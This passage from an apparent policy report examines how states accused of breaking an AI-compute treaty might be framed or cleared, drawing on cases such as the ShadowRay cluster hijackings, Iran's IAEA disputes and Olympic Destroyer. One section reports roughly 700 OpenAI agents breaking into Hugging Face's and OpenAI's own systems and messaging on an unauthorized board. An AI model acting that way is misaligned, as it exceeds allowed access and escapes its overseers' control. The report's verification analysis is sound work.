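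ByteDance does not appear to have said publicly what evidence led it to Tian. He denied the accusation, blamed another intern, and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumors about him. A log showing whose account had changed the code might not have proved who did it, because the account's owner could claim that someone else had used it.

ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). The outcome became widely known only in October 2026, through a Bloomberg article summarized in 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*. The court found that Tian had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and stripped him of all his wages.

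Tian now says he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admits this was wrong and calls it tit for tat, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Stopping a colleague's program is a much smaller offense than secretly planting code in a shared model, but a finding of breach of contract is consistent with either.

ByteDance owned the machines and employed everyone involved, yet outsiders still have two versions of what happened. A treaty verifier would start from a worse position, and would also have to consider that a government that had ordered a forbidden run could blame an innocent engineer for it.

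Spoiling a colleague's training run would not break the treaty rule in our example. But an insider who can change the code that controls a training run might also be able to make it last longer than planned, which could put the state in breach.

### Hijacked Ray clusters

The nearest real parallel to an unauthorized run involved Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across many machines. Anyone who can reach a Ray cluster's control page over the network can run jobs on the cluster without logging in. Anyscale, which develops Ray, considers this a feature because it expects customers to keep Ray on a closed network, but many customers left it open to the internet.

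In March 2024, Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* reported that intruders had taken over hundreds of these clusters. The oldest trace dated from 5 September 2023, so some intruders may have had access for about seven months. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalog of cyberattacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. The intruders mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency but also stole passwords and access keys. They could have tampered with AI models during training, but Oligo does not report that they did.

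In *ShadowRay 2.0*, which Oligo also published, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) estimated that a second campaign might have begun in September 2024. It was still going on in November 2025. By then the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet had grown from a few thousand to more than 230,000, though only some of those were vulnerable or already hijacked, and others were decoys set up to attract attackers. The new intruders also mined cryptocurrency. On one server they had access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and data, and they used some hijacked machines to attack other websites. When GitHub, which hosted their software, closed their account, they opened another within two hours.

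These intruders took care not to be noticed. They used about 60 percent of a machine's processors, which left the owner enough to keep working. On one cluster, Ray's control page showed the GPUs at 0 percent use while a hidden mining program was running on them.

An honest state in that position would see the chips listed as idle on its own control page and declare them idle, but the verifier's power meter would show that they were busy. The state would then have unexplained chip-hours and a false declaration, even though it made the declaration in good faith.

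If intruders took 60 percent of the computing at our example site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained use would reach 8 percent of yearly chip-hours in about seven weeks. At that level, compute accounting can no longer clear the site. A network tap would help here, because machines mining cryptocurrency exchange little data with each other, unlike machines training a large model.

### Hijacked machines compared with a training run

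The largest hijacked cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe had more than a thousand machines, but most of them probably had no AI chips, which would make the cluster less useful for a serious training run than its size suggests. They valued its computing at up to $4 million a year, which is at most $4,000 per machine, or about 46 cents an hour. At the time, a single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, rented for $3 to $4 an hour.

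Even if the whole $4 million had paid for A100s at $3 an hour, that would be only 1.3 million chip-hours a year. An A100 is about a third as fast as the H100 in our example, so those hours would equal about 420,000 H100-hours. The forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 70 million H100-hours, more than 160 times as much.

All the clusters hijacked in the first campaign might come closer. Oligo estimated that the machines were worth almost $1 billion together, and quoted a rental price of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. If the estimate refers to a year's rent at that price, and each machine had eight H100s, the intruders would have had about 48 million chip-hours in seven months, or roughly 70 percent of the forbidden run. That figure is probably far too high, because Oligo sells protection against this kind of attack, its estimate covers machines that "might have been compromised",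 and some of them had slower chips. The machines also belonged to hundreds of separate clusters without fast connections between them, so they would have been poorly suited to training one large model.

Hijackings of this size would matter much more under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require approval for any training run above 10²² operations. At the generous figure of 420,000 H100-hours a year, the intruders could exceed that threshold on the single large cluster in six days and reach the draft's outright ban at 10²⁴ in about 20 months.

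An insider at a large laboratory wouldn't have to steal nearly as much. If the laboratory is planning a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the additional 10²⁵ needed to reach the limit takes about 7 million chip-hours, or three days on 100,000 chips. The insider could hide those three days at the end of a month of legitimate work, when the chips are supposed to be busy. A laboratory that planned to stop at 5 × 10²⁵ would have about two weeks to notice that its run hadn't stopped. Staying well below the limit therefore gives some protection against framing, but the laboratory ends up with a weaker model.

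### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its production infrastructure. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using software tools. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. It made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), and Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) reports that it admitted responsibility for the attack. The agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

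OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done on both companies' networks, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behavior. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed only one or two agents were involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

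These findings are limited because OpenAI, the company under investigation, asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. That week included many of the key events, but in a treaty dispute a verifier would be unwise to let an accused state choose the dates, since the order to start a forbidden run could have come weeks earlier.

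The agents used OpenAI's machines on a large scale, for days, to do something OpenAI had not asked them to do, though they did not carry out a forbidden training run. If agents like these could schedule jobs at a laboratory, they might start or extend a training run without any person deciding to. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) already lists misaligned AI agents, hostile states, insiders and terrorist organizations among those who might secretly tamper with AI systems.

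The case also suggests that verifiers should be patient with an accused state's first account. An early estimate of one or two agents was too low by a factor of several hundred. A state that has just discovered an intrusion may make similar mistakes, and a verifier that treated each correction as evidence of lying would punish states for speaking early.

### When every measurement is correct

Suppose someone extends the laboratory's run by three days, and the verifier investigates. The power readings, the stored network traffic and the repeated computations all confirm that the run went just over the limit, so the state strengthens the case against itself by cooperating. Better meters won't help, because the state is disputing who decided to extend the run, not what the chips did.

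Compute accounting can still help the investigators a little by showing when the extra work began and which machines did it, so they know which hours of which logs to read. Even if international law held the state responsible for a run on its territory, its treaty partners would presumably respond differently to an intrusion than to a government's decision to cheat.

### Evidence of who started the run

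Access logs are the obvious place to start an investigation, but if only the state holds them, a guilty government or an intruder with administrator control could have rewritten them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls and tamper-proof logging for AI infrastructure. Under a treaty, the state could send the verifier a hash of its access logs every hour, so that nobody could change old entries unnoticed.

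This arrangement doesn't stop anyone from writing a false entry. It is most useful when the log comes from a system the suspect doesn't control. For example, an engineer who can edit training code may not be able to edit the badge records at the door. But badge records are little help against an intruder who came in over the network.

Account histories are more specific and can show which account extended the run, whether that account had done anything similar before, and where its user was logged in. But the ShadowRay intruders stole passwords and access keys, so an account name may identify only another victim. The ByteDance case shows how hard it can be to identify the person responsible, even when all the suspects work at the same company.

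A laboratory could make its account histories more informative by requiring two named people to approve any change that takes a run past a certain size. If the approvals are missing, someone bypassed the normal process, which is what an intruder would do. But a government that wanted to blame an intruder could order its staff to bypass it too. Investigators would then have to rely on interviews, and on whether the people who should have approved the run were surprised by it.

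The investigators can also check who received the output. In the ShadowRay campaigns, the profits from mining went to accounts that the intruders controlled. Oligo found the name of one such account in the commands left on a hijacked machine, and saw that it ranked 148th among the 3,216 miners in a shared mining pool. A record like that would do much to clear the owner of the machines, who had paid for the electricity and earned nothing.

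A training run produces a model. If someone copied the finished model to a server abroad and nobody in the inspected state ever used it, theft is a plausible explanation, but a government could also send the model to a foreign server that it secretly controls.

A framer who only wants a verdict against the state has no use for the model and may leave it there. The state then has the product of the violation, which in the case of the extended run is a slightly better version of a model it was building anyway. The laboratory could go back to the last snapshot it had saved before crossing the limit. If it had given the verifier a hash of that snapshot at the time, it could prove that this was the right one, but not that it had deleted every copy of the later version.

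Finally, if the state reported the intrusion before anyone accused it, that is evidence of its innocence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state whose machines have been hijacked discovers and reports it before the verifier raises an alarm half of the time, while a cheating state makes such a report one time in 20. An early report then multiplies the odds of innocence by ten. The absence of one roughly halves them, because half of the honest states would not have reported early either.

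A state's silence is therefore weak evidence of guilt, and the real cases suggest that honest states would often be silent too. Some owners of hijacked Ray clusters apparently didn't notice the hijacking for months. OpenAI identified its own agents only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Early reports of intrusions would lose some of their value once cheating states learned to make them. A government could run the forbidden training, wait until it had the model, and then announce that it had been hacked. The treaty could make this riskier by requiring any state that reports an intrusion to freeze its logs and hand over the affected machines immediately. A real victim would lose some computing time and perhaps some secrets, but a cheating state would have to give investigators the evidence before it had time to alter it.

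## Two disputed findings in Iran on uranium traces and destroyed cameras

An accused state that blames outsiders for evidence found in its buildings needs more than its word to support the claim. No such claim has been tested under an AI treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has twice had to judge evidence in Iran that the government blamed on others. In 2003 its inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium, and in 2021 they found that the recording from a wrecked surveillance camera was missing. Nobody is known to have tried to frame Iran in either case, but the inspectors still had to work out whether Iran or someone else was responsible.

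### Enriched uranium in a Tehran workshop

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to 5 percent, and nuclear weapons usually need around 90 percent. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more.

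In February 2003, after months of questions from the IAEA, Iran admitted it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz. It also admitted that the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, had made centrifuge parts, but said nobody had tested centrifuges with uranium there or anywhere else in the country. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), Iran denied inspectors access to the workshop that month and refused to let them take samples in March. It moved the equipment to another company and renovated part of the workshop to hide the use of nuclear material.

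Inspectors finally took samples in August. They do this by wiping surfaces with cloth, and a laboratory then measures the isotopes in individual uranium particles too small to see. According to an IAEA report of November 2003, the Kalaye samples contained both low-enriched and highly enriched particles that did not match the material Iran had declared.

Iran said the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. In October 2003 it admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye after all, though it said it had never used them to enrich uranium beyond 1.2 percent. Its explanation for the particles was hard to check because it had bought the parts through a smuggling network. In autumn 2004 it still claimed not to know where the parts came from, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington.

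### What the particles could show without the seller's help

By November 2004 the IAEA had taken about 300 samples at the places where Iran said it had made, handled or stored centrifuge parts. The results mostly fitted Iran's account. Parts made in Iran carried mainly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Inspectors found particles enriched to around 54 percent on imported parts, on rotors assembled from them, and in the chemical traps of the pilot plant at Natanz. The plant couldn't have made the particles in its traps, because they were found before it started operating.

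The samples from Kalaye and the imported parts also contained practically no depleted uranium, the waste that enrichment leaves behind. For each kilogram of product, the waste in kilograms is

(p − f) / (f − w)

where p, f and w are the percentages of uranium-235 in the product, the starting material and the waste. If a plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste, one kilogram of 54 percent uranium comes with about 130 kilograms of depleted uranium. A workshop that had secretly produced the one would probably have had traces of the other. Parts from a foreign plant could be free of it if they came from the machines that handled only the more enriched gas.

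Many of the particles also contained unusually large amounts of uranium-236, an isotope that forms inside reactors and is almost absent from natural uranium. This suggested that someone had enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. Some data from a possible country of origin also showed raised uranium-236, but at a different level, which made a foreign source more believable but did not identify it.

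Other results were awkward for Iran. Uranium particles enriched to about 36 percent were concentrated mainly in one room at Kalaye and on balancing machines that had once stood in the workshop, which contaminated imports did not obviously explain. The amount of contamination in one Kalaye room suggested "more than just trace quantities", according to an earlier IAEA report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*. Data from the state that had supplied most of the parts also indicated that some of the highly enriched particles came from elsewhere.

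The IAEA concluded that the samples tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where much of the contamination came from. But it did not rule out secret enrichment in Iran, an undeclared purchase of uranium, or contaminated equipment from another supplier.

### Pakistan's reference parts

To get further, the inspectors needed parts that Iran had never handled but that came from the same source. That source was Pakistan, where the nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold parts from the country's weapons program to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had given the IAEA its own measurements, but the agency wanted to take samples itself.

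Pakistan was reluctant. Its foreign ministry spokesman denied on 14 March 2005 that it had received any request for parts, then confirmed one 11 days later, according to Dawn's *Islamabad gets IAEA request for N-parts*. The foreign minister then set conditions, which are reproduced in Iran Watch's *News Summary on Centrifuge Contamination in Iran* (2005): the parts would never leave Pakistani custody, Pakistani experts would watch the analysis and see the results, and the parts would be returned to Pakistan afterwards.

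The parts reached the IAEA on 21 May. In a statement for the agency, Goldschmidt (2005) expected the analysis to take about two months. In August, scientists from the United States, France, Japan, Britain and Russia matched the highly enriched particles from Iran to the Pakistani equipment. *Scientists vindicate Iranian uranium claim*, in The Irish Times, quoted a senior official as saying, "The biggest smoking gun that everyone was waving is now eliminated." The American role made the finding more credible because the Bush administration had cited the particles as evidence that Iran was making material for a bomb.

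On 2 September 2005, about two years after the Kalaye samples, the IAEA reported that most of the highly enriched particles had come from imported Pakistani parts. It had waited 21 months for the parts, then took less than four months to examine them and report. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out in *IAEA Clears Iran on HEU* that before the parts arrived, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, could say only that Iran's story was plausible.

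The match was strong evidence against enrichment in Iran, but weaker evidence about how the uranium got there. The particles might also have matched if Iran had secretly bought enriched uranium from Khan's network. Contaminated parts were the simpler explanation because so many of the particles were on them.

According to the Arms Control Association, the September report found that no definite conclusion was possible about the remaining highly enriched particles or the low-enriched ones, although a Western diplomat had told reporters it would call the contamination issue resolved. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) reports that samples from a place abroad where the smugglers had supposedly stored the parts in the mid-1990s showed no trace of nuclear material. That didn't help Iran, although sealed crates might leave no trace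 a decade later. A diplomat quoted by Lewis (2005) thought the question of the low-enriched particles would probably never be solved, and the IAEA (2006) was still investigating it in January 2006.

Uranium particles enriched to 36 and 54 percent were also found on vacuum equipment from Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that Iran bulldozed before inspectors could visit, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Iran again blamed the supplier. That may well have been true, since a supplier can contaminate more than one shipment, but by then Iran could give the same explanation for almost any particle of this kind.

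### A false suspicion and real violations

On 24 September 2005, three weeks after the report that largely supported Iran on the particles, the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*). The board based its resolution (IAEA 2005) on breaches that the agency had described in November 2003, and also cited Iran's history of concealment.

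One example of that concealment involved 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas that Iran had imported in 1991 without declaring it. When inspectors found that the gas was missing, Iran said it had leaked from faulty valves, but later admitted using it to test centrifuges. Yet Iran's innocent explanation for most of the particles was largely true, so an inspector who judged each claim by Iran's general honesty would have wrongly rejected it.

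Iran's concealment also weakened its defense. Inspectors never saw the Kalaye equipment in place, and the IAEA complained that the renovation had hampered its efforts to settle questions about the enrichment program. If the particles came from imported parts, samples from the undisturbed machines might have shown this much sooner. A state framed under an AI treaty could make the same mistake by clearing out a data hall to protect an unrelated military project.

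The misleading particles also led to a real discovery, as Iran admitted its secret centrifuge tests only after the Kalaye samples came back. A state with something else to hide is therefore a more attractive target for a rival planning a false alarm, because the investigation may uncover a real violation even if it clears the state of the planted one.

### The cameras at Karaj

The 2021 dispute was over missing evidence. A workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges, and the IAEA monitored it with four cameras as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings. The cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, but Iran said it would release the footage only after the United States lifted its sanctions.

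On 23 June someone attacked the workshop. Iran first suggested it had foiled the sabotage, but satellite images showed parts of the roof missing, as BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. Iran blamed Israel. Iran removed all four cameras and did not show them to inspectors until 4 September, more than ten weeks after the attack.

One camera was destroyed, another was badly damaged, and two looked intact, according to the IAEA's *Verificación y vigilancia en la República Islámica del Irán* (2021), the Spanish edition of its September report. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without viewing them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing, and the debris contained no fragments of them.

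An Iranian official said that the attack had destroyed the camera's memory, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). Asked whether it could have vanished that way, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said, "We have doubts about that" (AFP's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021)). The lack of fragments makes Iran's account harder to believe, but a careless cleanup could also explain why none were found. Iranian investigators might have kept the memory unit to study the attack, or officials might have hidden it because of what it had recorded. Since Iran alone had the debris for ten weeks, inspectors who examined it later could hardly tell these possibilities apart.

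### Iran's suspicion that the cameras helped the attackers

Iran gave several reasons for not allowing new cameras. In September its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the cameras were unnecessary because other countries had not kept their side of the 2015 deal, according to The Independent. Later that month Iran argued that its latest agreement with the IAEA did not cover Karaj. In October it wrote that its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack. It asked the agency to waive the cameras' legal immunity so Iranian investigators could examine them.

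The changing reasons weaken the claim. But a country that had just been attacked would have good cause to examine foreign equipment in the damaged building, and secretly using a camera to help the attackers would have been a serious betrayal.

Grossi categorically rejected the idea. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), his reasons were that the cameras were commercial models and that the agency checked each one on delivery and tracked it afterward. Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) reports that he also called the suspicion "absurd" and said the cameras were tamper-proof and could not transmit data remotely once installed.

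If Grossi was right that the cameras couldn't transmit, attackers could not have used them to watch the workshop live. But Iran had to rely on the IAEA's account of how it had handled the cameras, much as China had to rely on Nvidia's assurance that the H20 contained no backdoor. Grossi maintained the cameras' immunity but offered to let Iranian officials inspect them with IAEA staff present. That was a better response than calling the idea that attackers had used them absurd.

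On 15 December the two sides agreed that Iranian security and judicial officials would analyze a sample camera in the presence of inspectors, and that new cameras would go into the workshop before the end of the month (IAEA, 2021). Examining a sample can show whether that model has a hidden transmitter, but not whether someone altered the camera that the attack destroyed. To check that, the Iranian officials would have needed the missing parts.

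### What the IAEA lost

Inspectors call an unbroken record of a place or object "continuity of knowledge". It shows them what has happened since their last visit, so they don't have to check everything again. The record at Karaj broke in two ways.

The missing storage medium probably held about a month of footage from one camera. Inspectors had last replaced the storage media around 24 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*, and the attack came on 23 June. The larger gap began when Iran took down all four cameras, which left the workshop unrecorded for about six months, until the end of December. The attackers caused the first gap, or perhaps gave Iran an excuse for it, but Iran's own decisions caused most of the second.

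Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop once in September and twice in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, which also mentions reports that production had resumed in the meantime. The IAEA could not confirm or rule that out. An inspector who returned in January could count only the rotor tubes still in the workshop and would miss any made there and taken elsewhere.

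The IAEA couldn't immediately see what the new cameras recorded, because Iran kept those recordings too. In January 2022 Iran told the agency that it would make the parts in Esfahan instead, and the destroyed camera's footage was still missing, according to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut.

### A six-month gap in an AI data center

The cameras at Karaj most resemble the power meters, network taps and logs that would monitor AI chips. Suppose an explosion wrecks this equipment at the 100,000-chip site from the earlier example, and the government keeps inspectors out for six months. The chips could do 438 million chip-hours of work in that time, enough for six forbidden runs of 10²⁶ operations. When inspectors returned, they could count the chips, but today's chips would have no record of any work done in that time.

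The gap would at least have a known upper limit, since a chip can do only so much work in an hour. Outside evidence might lower that limit. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them running at full power use about 70 megawatts before cooling. The local power company would notice that, though in some countries the government under suspicion owns the company.

Digital records can be stored in several places, unlike the cameras' recordings, which had no copies. If a network tap sent the verifier an hourly hash of the traffic and stored copies of it in two or three buildings, an honest state would lose at most the last hour of records before an attack.

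The IAEA allows equipment that doesn't regularly send data to its headquarters to run for up to three months between services. That would be too long for a site that can complete a forbidden run in about a month. But a device that sends data out gives the inspected state more reason to suspect spying. Grossi defended the cameras by saying that they couldn't transmit data remotely, and he couldn't have said that about such a device. Cankaya's network taps solve part of this problem by giving the state a copy of everything the verifier's device sends.

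Copies can't fill a period when nothing was recording. An honest state whose monitoring equipment has been destroyed should therefore let the verifier replace it quickly, even if the state suspects that the old equipment helped the attackers. It could ask to inspect each replacement first and keep the damaged devices under joint seal for later investigation. If the state delays for months, as Iran did, the delay may look worse than the original loss.

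### Reference chips and exact copies

The closest AI equivalent of the uranium particles would be a physical change inside a chip, such as a Trojan added before delivery. Chips from the same batch that the accused state never handled could then serve as reference samples, as the Pakistani parts did.

The investigation embarrassed Pakistan, but Pakistan was not Iran's accuser. With AI chips, the supplier's government may be the accused state's main rival. If that rival had altered the chips, it could refuse to provide reference samples or choose unaltered ones. Even a neutral supplier might take as long as Pakistan did to provide them.

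The parties could avoid much of this by randomly setting aside some chips from every shipment and storing them in a third country under both governments' seals. Nobody would then have to ask the supplier for samples after an alarm. But if someone had altered only a few chips, the stored ones would probably all be clean, so clean samples would not prove that the state had altered its own chips.

Uranium from a particular plant carries a mixture of isotopes that depends on what went into the plant and how its operators ran it, so a forger would have needed equipment or material with the same history to imitate the particles in Iran. There is no comparable test for signed records and files. A stolen attestation key produces the same signatures as the original, and a copied log doesn't show which computer made the copy.

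Even for uranium, investigators can use isotopes to identify where the material came from, but they need other evidence, such as shipping papers and interviews, to find out who brought it in and why. If someone in Khan's network had deliberately scattered contaminated dust in an Iranian workshop, it would have matched Pakistan's parts just as well.

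## Planted evidence in the Olympic Destroyer cyberattack

Nobody seems to have planted the uranium particles in Iran, but the hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics did plant a false clue pointing to North Korea. Researchers publicly exposed the clue as false within a month by comparing it with the program that contained it. The United States took more than two and a half years to charge anyone.

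### The attack and three early suspects

On the evening of 9 February 2018, a destructive program spread through computers serving the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It disrupted internet access, broadcasts and the official website during the opening ceremony. Many people couldn't print their tickets, which left seats empty, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018). Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that the program also stopped the lifts at one ski resort. The organizers restored their systems within about 12 hours. Two days later they confirmed the cyberattack but didn't say who was behind it.

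Hackers often reuse code, so security companies compared the program, which they named Olympic Destroyer, with older malware. Within days they found links to three countries. On 12 February, Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, pointed out similarities to NotPetya, malware that Western intelligence agencies blame on Russia. The same day, the Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese hackers. About 18.5 percent of the code matched a password-stealing tool that one Chinese group had used, but that tool was based on a program anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for making encryption keys that it had previously seen only in another Chinese group's malware.

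Other clues pointed to the Lazarus group, hackers widely believed to work for North Korea. Olympic Destroyer destroyed large files by overwriting only their beginnings, as a Lazarus program did. Olympic Destroyer also looked for a file whose name resembled file names in malware from a Lazarus bank theft in Bangladesh. But Cisco Talos noted that another company had already published descriptions of both traits, so anyone could have copied them.

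Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, did not name a culprit but suggested that overlaps with so many unrelated groups might be a deliberate attempt to confuse researchers. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) reported that by 25 February anonymous US officials had blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and claimed that it had used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. The later indictment matches their account, but outsiders could not check the claim at the time, and Kaspersky complained that such reports "only spread rumors".

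### A record of the wrong tools

The strongest clue against North Korea was the Rich header, a small hidden record that Microsoft's Visual Studio adds to the Windows programs it builds. Few people knew how to read it. The record lists the tools that made the program, their versions, and how many pieces each one made. These lists usually differ between programs, so the record can serve as a fingerprint.

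On 13 February, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the wiper's Rich header was identical to one in Lazarus malware and matched no other file the company knew of, malicious or harmless. This would normally be very good evidence that Lazarus wrote the wiper, but some of the researchers doubted it. Lazarus had no obvious reason to attack the Games, and the North Korean leader's sister was at the opening ceremony. The methods didn't fit well either. Lazarus protected its hidden code with passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the malware, whereas these attackers used "123" and left it in the program.

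The researchers therefore checked whether the header was accurate. It listed tools from Visual Studio 6, but the wiper referred to a Windows file that didn't exist when that version came out. The wiper also contained startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers reconstructed the wiper's code and built it with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header, which listed 58 pieces from the C compiler instead of 11. Microsoft's standard tools couldn't have produced the original header for that program. But the header exactly described the Lazarus program, so someone must have copied it from there.

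Another copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning website on the day of the attack, and its header appeared genuine. In this version, the attackers had removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

According to the malware catalog Malpedia, Kaspersky published its proof on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. An honest state under a precautionary pause during that time would have lost nearly a month of computing.

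Kaspersky named no culprit. It noticed that the attackers had used internet services favored by a known Russian group, but wondered whether someone was framing that group too. Even a reader who suspects Kaspersky, a Russian company, of sparing Russia can verify its proof that the header was copied, because anyone with the file and the right version of Visual Studio can repeat the test. A framed state would want evidence that its accusers could check for themselves.

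### The charges against Russian officers

On 15 October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six GRU officers for a series of cyberattacks and accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that in the months before the attack, the hackers studied Lazarus malware to imitate it. It dates their preparations to 4 December 2017, the day before the International Olympic Committee barred Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of a state doping program.

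The indictment relies more on what the hackers allegedly did than on similarities in code. In the days before the attack, one officer set up email accounts in the name of the head of a company that supplied timekeeping devices for the Games. He used some of the same internet infrastructure as the attack. Shortly after launching the wiper, the hackers logged into a server in Moscow to look for news about its effects.

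If these allegations are true, they are much stronger evidence than a resemblance between two programs. But the indictment doesn't explain how investigators learned any of this. In its press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), the US Department of Justice thanks Google, Cisco, South Korea and Britain's intelligence services, among others, so the evidence was probably a mixture of company records and secret intelligence. The release also describes the charges as "merely accusations". Moscow has repeatedly denied the allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

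Researchers took 27 days to discredit the best evidence against North Korea, but public charges against anyone took 32 months. A framed state most urgently needs the false evidence discredited. Deterring framers depends more on charges, and a government planning to frame a rival might not worry much about charges that come so late, against officers it can keep at home.

### Genuine Iranian tools in Russian hands

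Analysts could tell the header was fake because it described a different program. A forger can avoid that mistake by using another group's real tools. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US National Security Agency reported that Turla, a hacking group suspected to be based in Russia, had done this with tools that were very likely Iranian.

According to the NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), Turla broke into the Iranian hackers' systems and took passwords, lists of victims and the code for building their tools. It also had the cryptographic keys needed to control Iranian software already installed on victims' computers. In other cases it used the Iranians' servers to deliver its own malware. In *Hacking the hackers*, Stubbs (2019) reports that Turla used Iranian tools and servers to break into organizations in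 at least 20 countries over 18 months. A British official told him that this let Turla pose as "an adversary which victims would expect to target them".

The tools and keys were genuine, so investigators had to look at how the hackers used them. On some victims' computers, a server linked to the Iranians had apparently installed the software, and a server linked to Turla had connected to it later. Turla had also searched the internet for the Iranians' back doors, and one log that investigators recovered listed more than 3,500 addresses it had tried. The Iranians would have had little need to search for back doors they had installed themselves.

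A framer that had stolen a state's attestation keys might make a similar mistake. For example, it might sign a record of forbidden work for a chip that the verifier's register listed as away for repair that week. The signature would be valid, but the mismatch would show that the framer didn't know where the chip was.

Investigators found that log partly by luck, and their work was slow. The NCSC first warned about Turla's use of these tools in November 2017, almost two years before it announced that the tools were Iranian. Turla also seems to have been more interested in gaining access and hiding its role than in getting Iran blamed. British officials told Stubbs that they knew of no public incident wrongly blamed on Iran because of the operation.

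### How much one mismatch proves

These cases suggest that forgers have the harder job, because they must make every trait agree while investigators need only one that doesn't. If a forger has a chance q of getting each trait right, and the traits are independent, then the chance of getting all n of them right is

qⁿ

If a forger has a 90 percent chance of faking each of ten traits correctly, the forger will get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. Investigators who check all ten would catch the forgery the other 65 percent of the time.

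But investigators have to keep checking after they find a match. Kaspersky's researchers looked more closely partly because North Korea had no obvious motive. A state accused of a forbidden training run would have a motive, so an investigator who found a match might see no reason to doubt it.

Genuine evidence can contain mismatches too. Clocks run wrong, software has bugs, and technicians forget to update registers. If each of the ten traits has a 2 percent chance of disagreeing by accident, about 18 percent of genuine records will contain at least one mismatch. A guilty state could point to such a mismatch and claim that someone had forged the record. The Rich header was much stronger evidence of forgery than a wrong clock would be, because ordinary tools couldn't have caused the mismatch by accident and the header fitted another program exactly.

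A guilty state could also plant the mismatch itself. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had put a flawed forgery in its own malware so that researchers would clear the group. It thought this unlikely, partly because attackers can't easily predict how closely researchers will look. A state cheating on a treaty might know exactly how closely inspectors will look, if the parties had agreed on the tests in advance. It could then add a detectable flaw to its real records for inspectors to find. A mismatch is therefore more convincing when the accused state had no chance to alter the evidence.

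### Deceptions that nobody has exposed

In a later post, Kaspersky wrote that the attackers had made "serious mistakes" that helped it prove the forgery. A more careful group could have built the wiper with Visual Studio 6, so that the header matched the tools actually used. If that had worked, the attack might now be listed as a North Korean operation, and nobody would count it as a deception.

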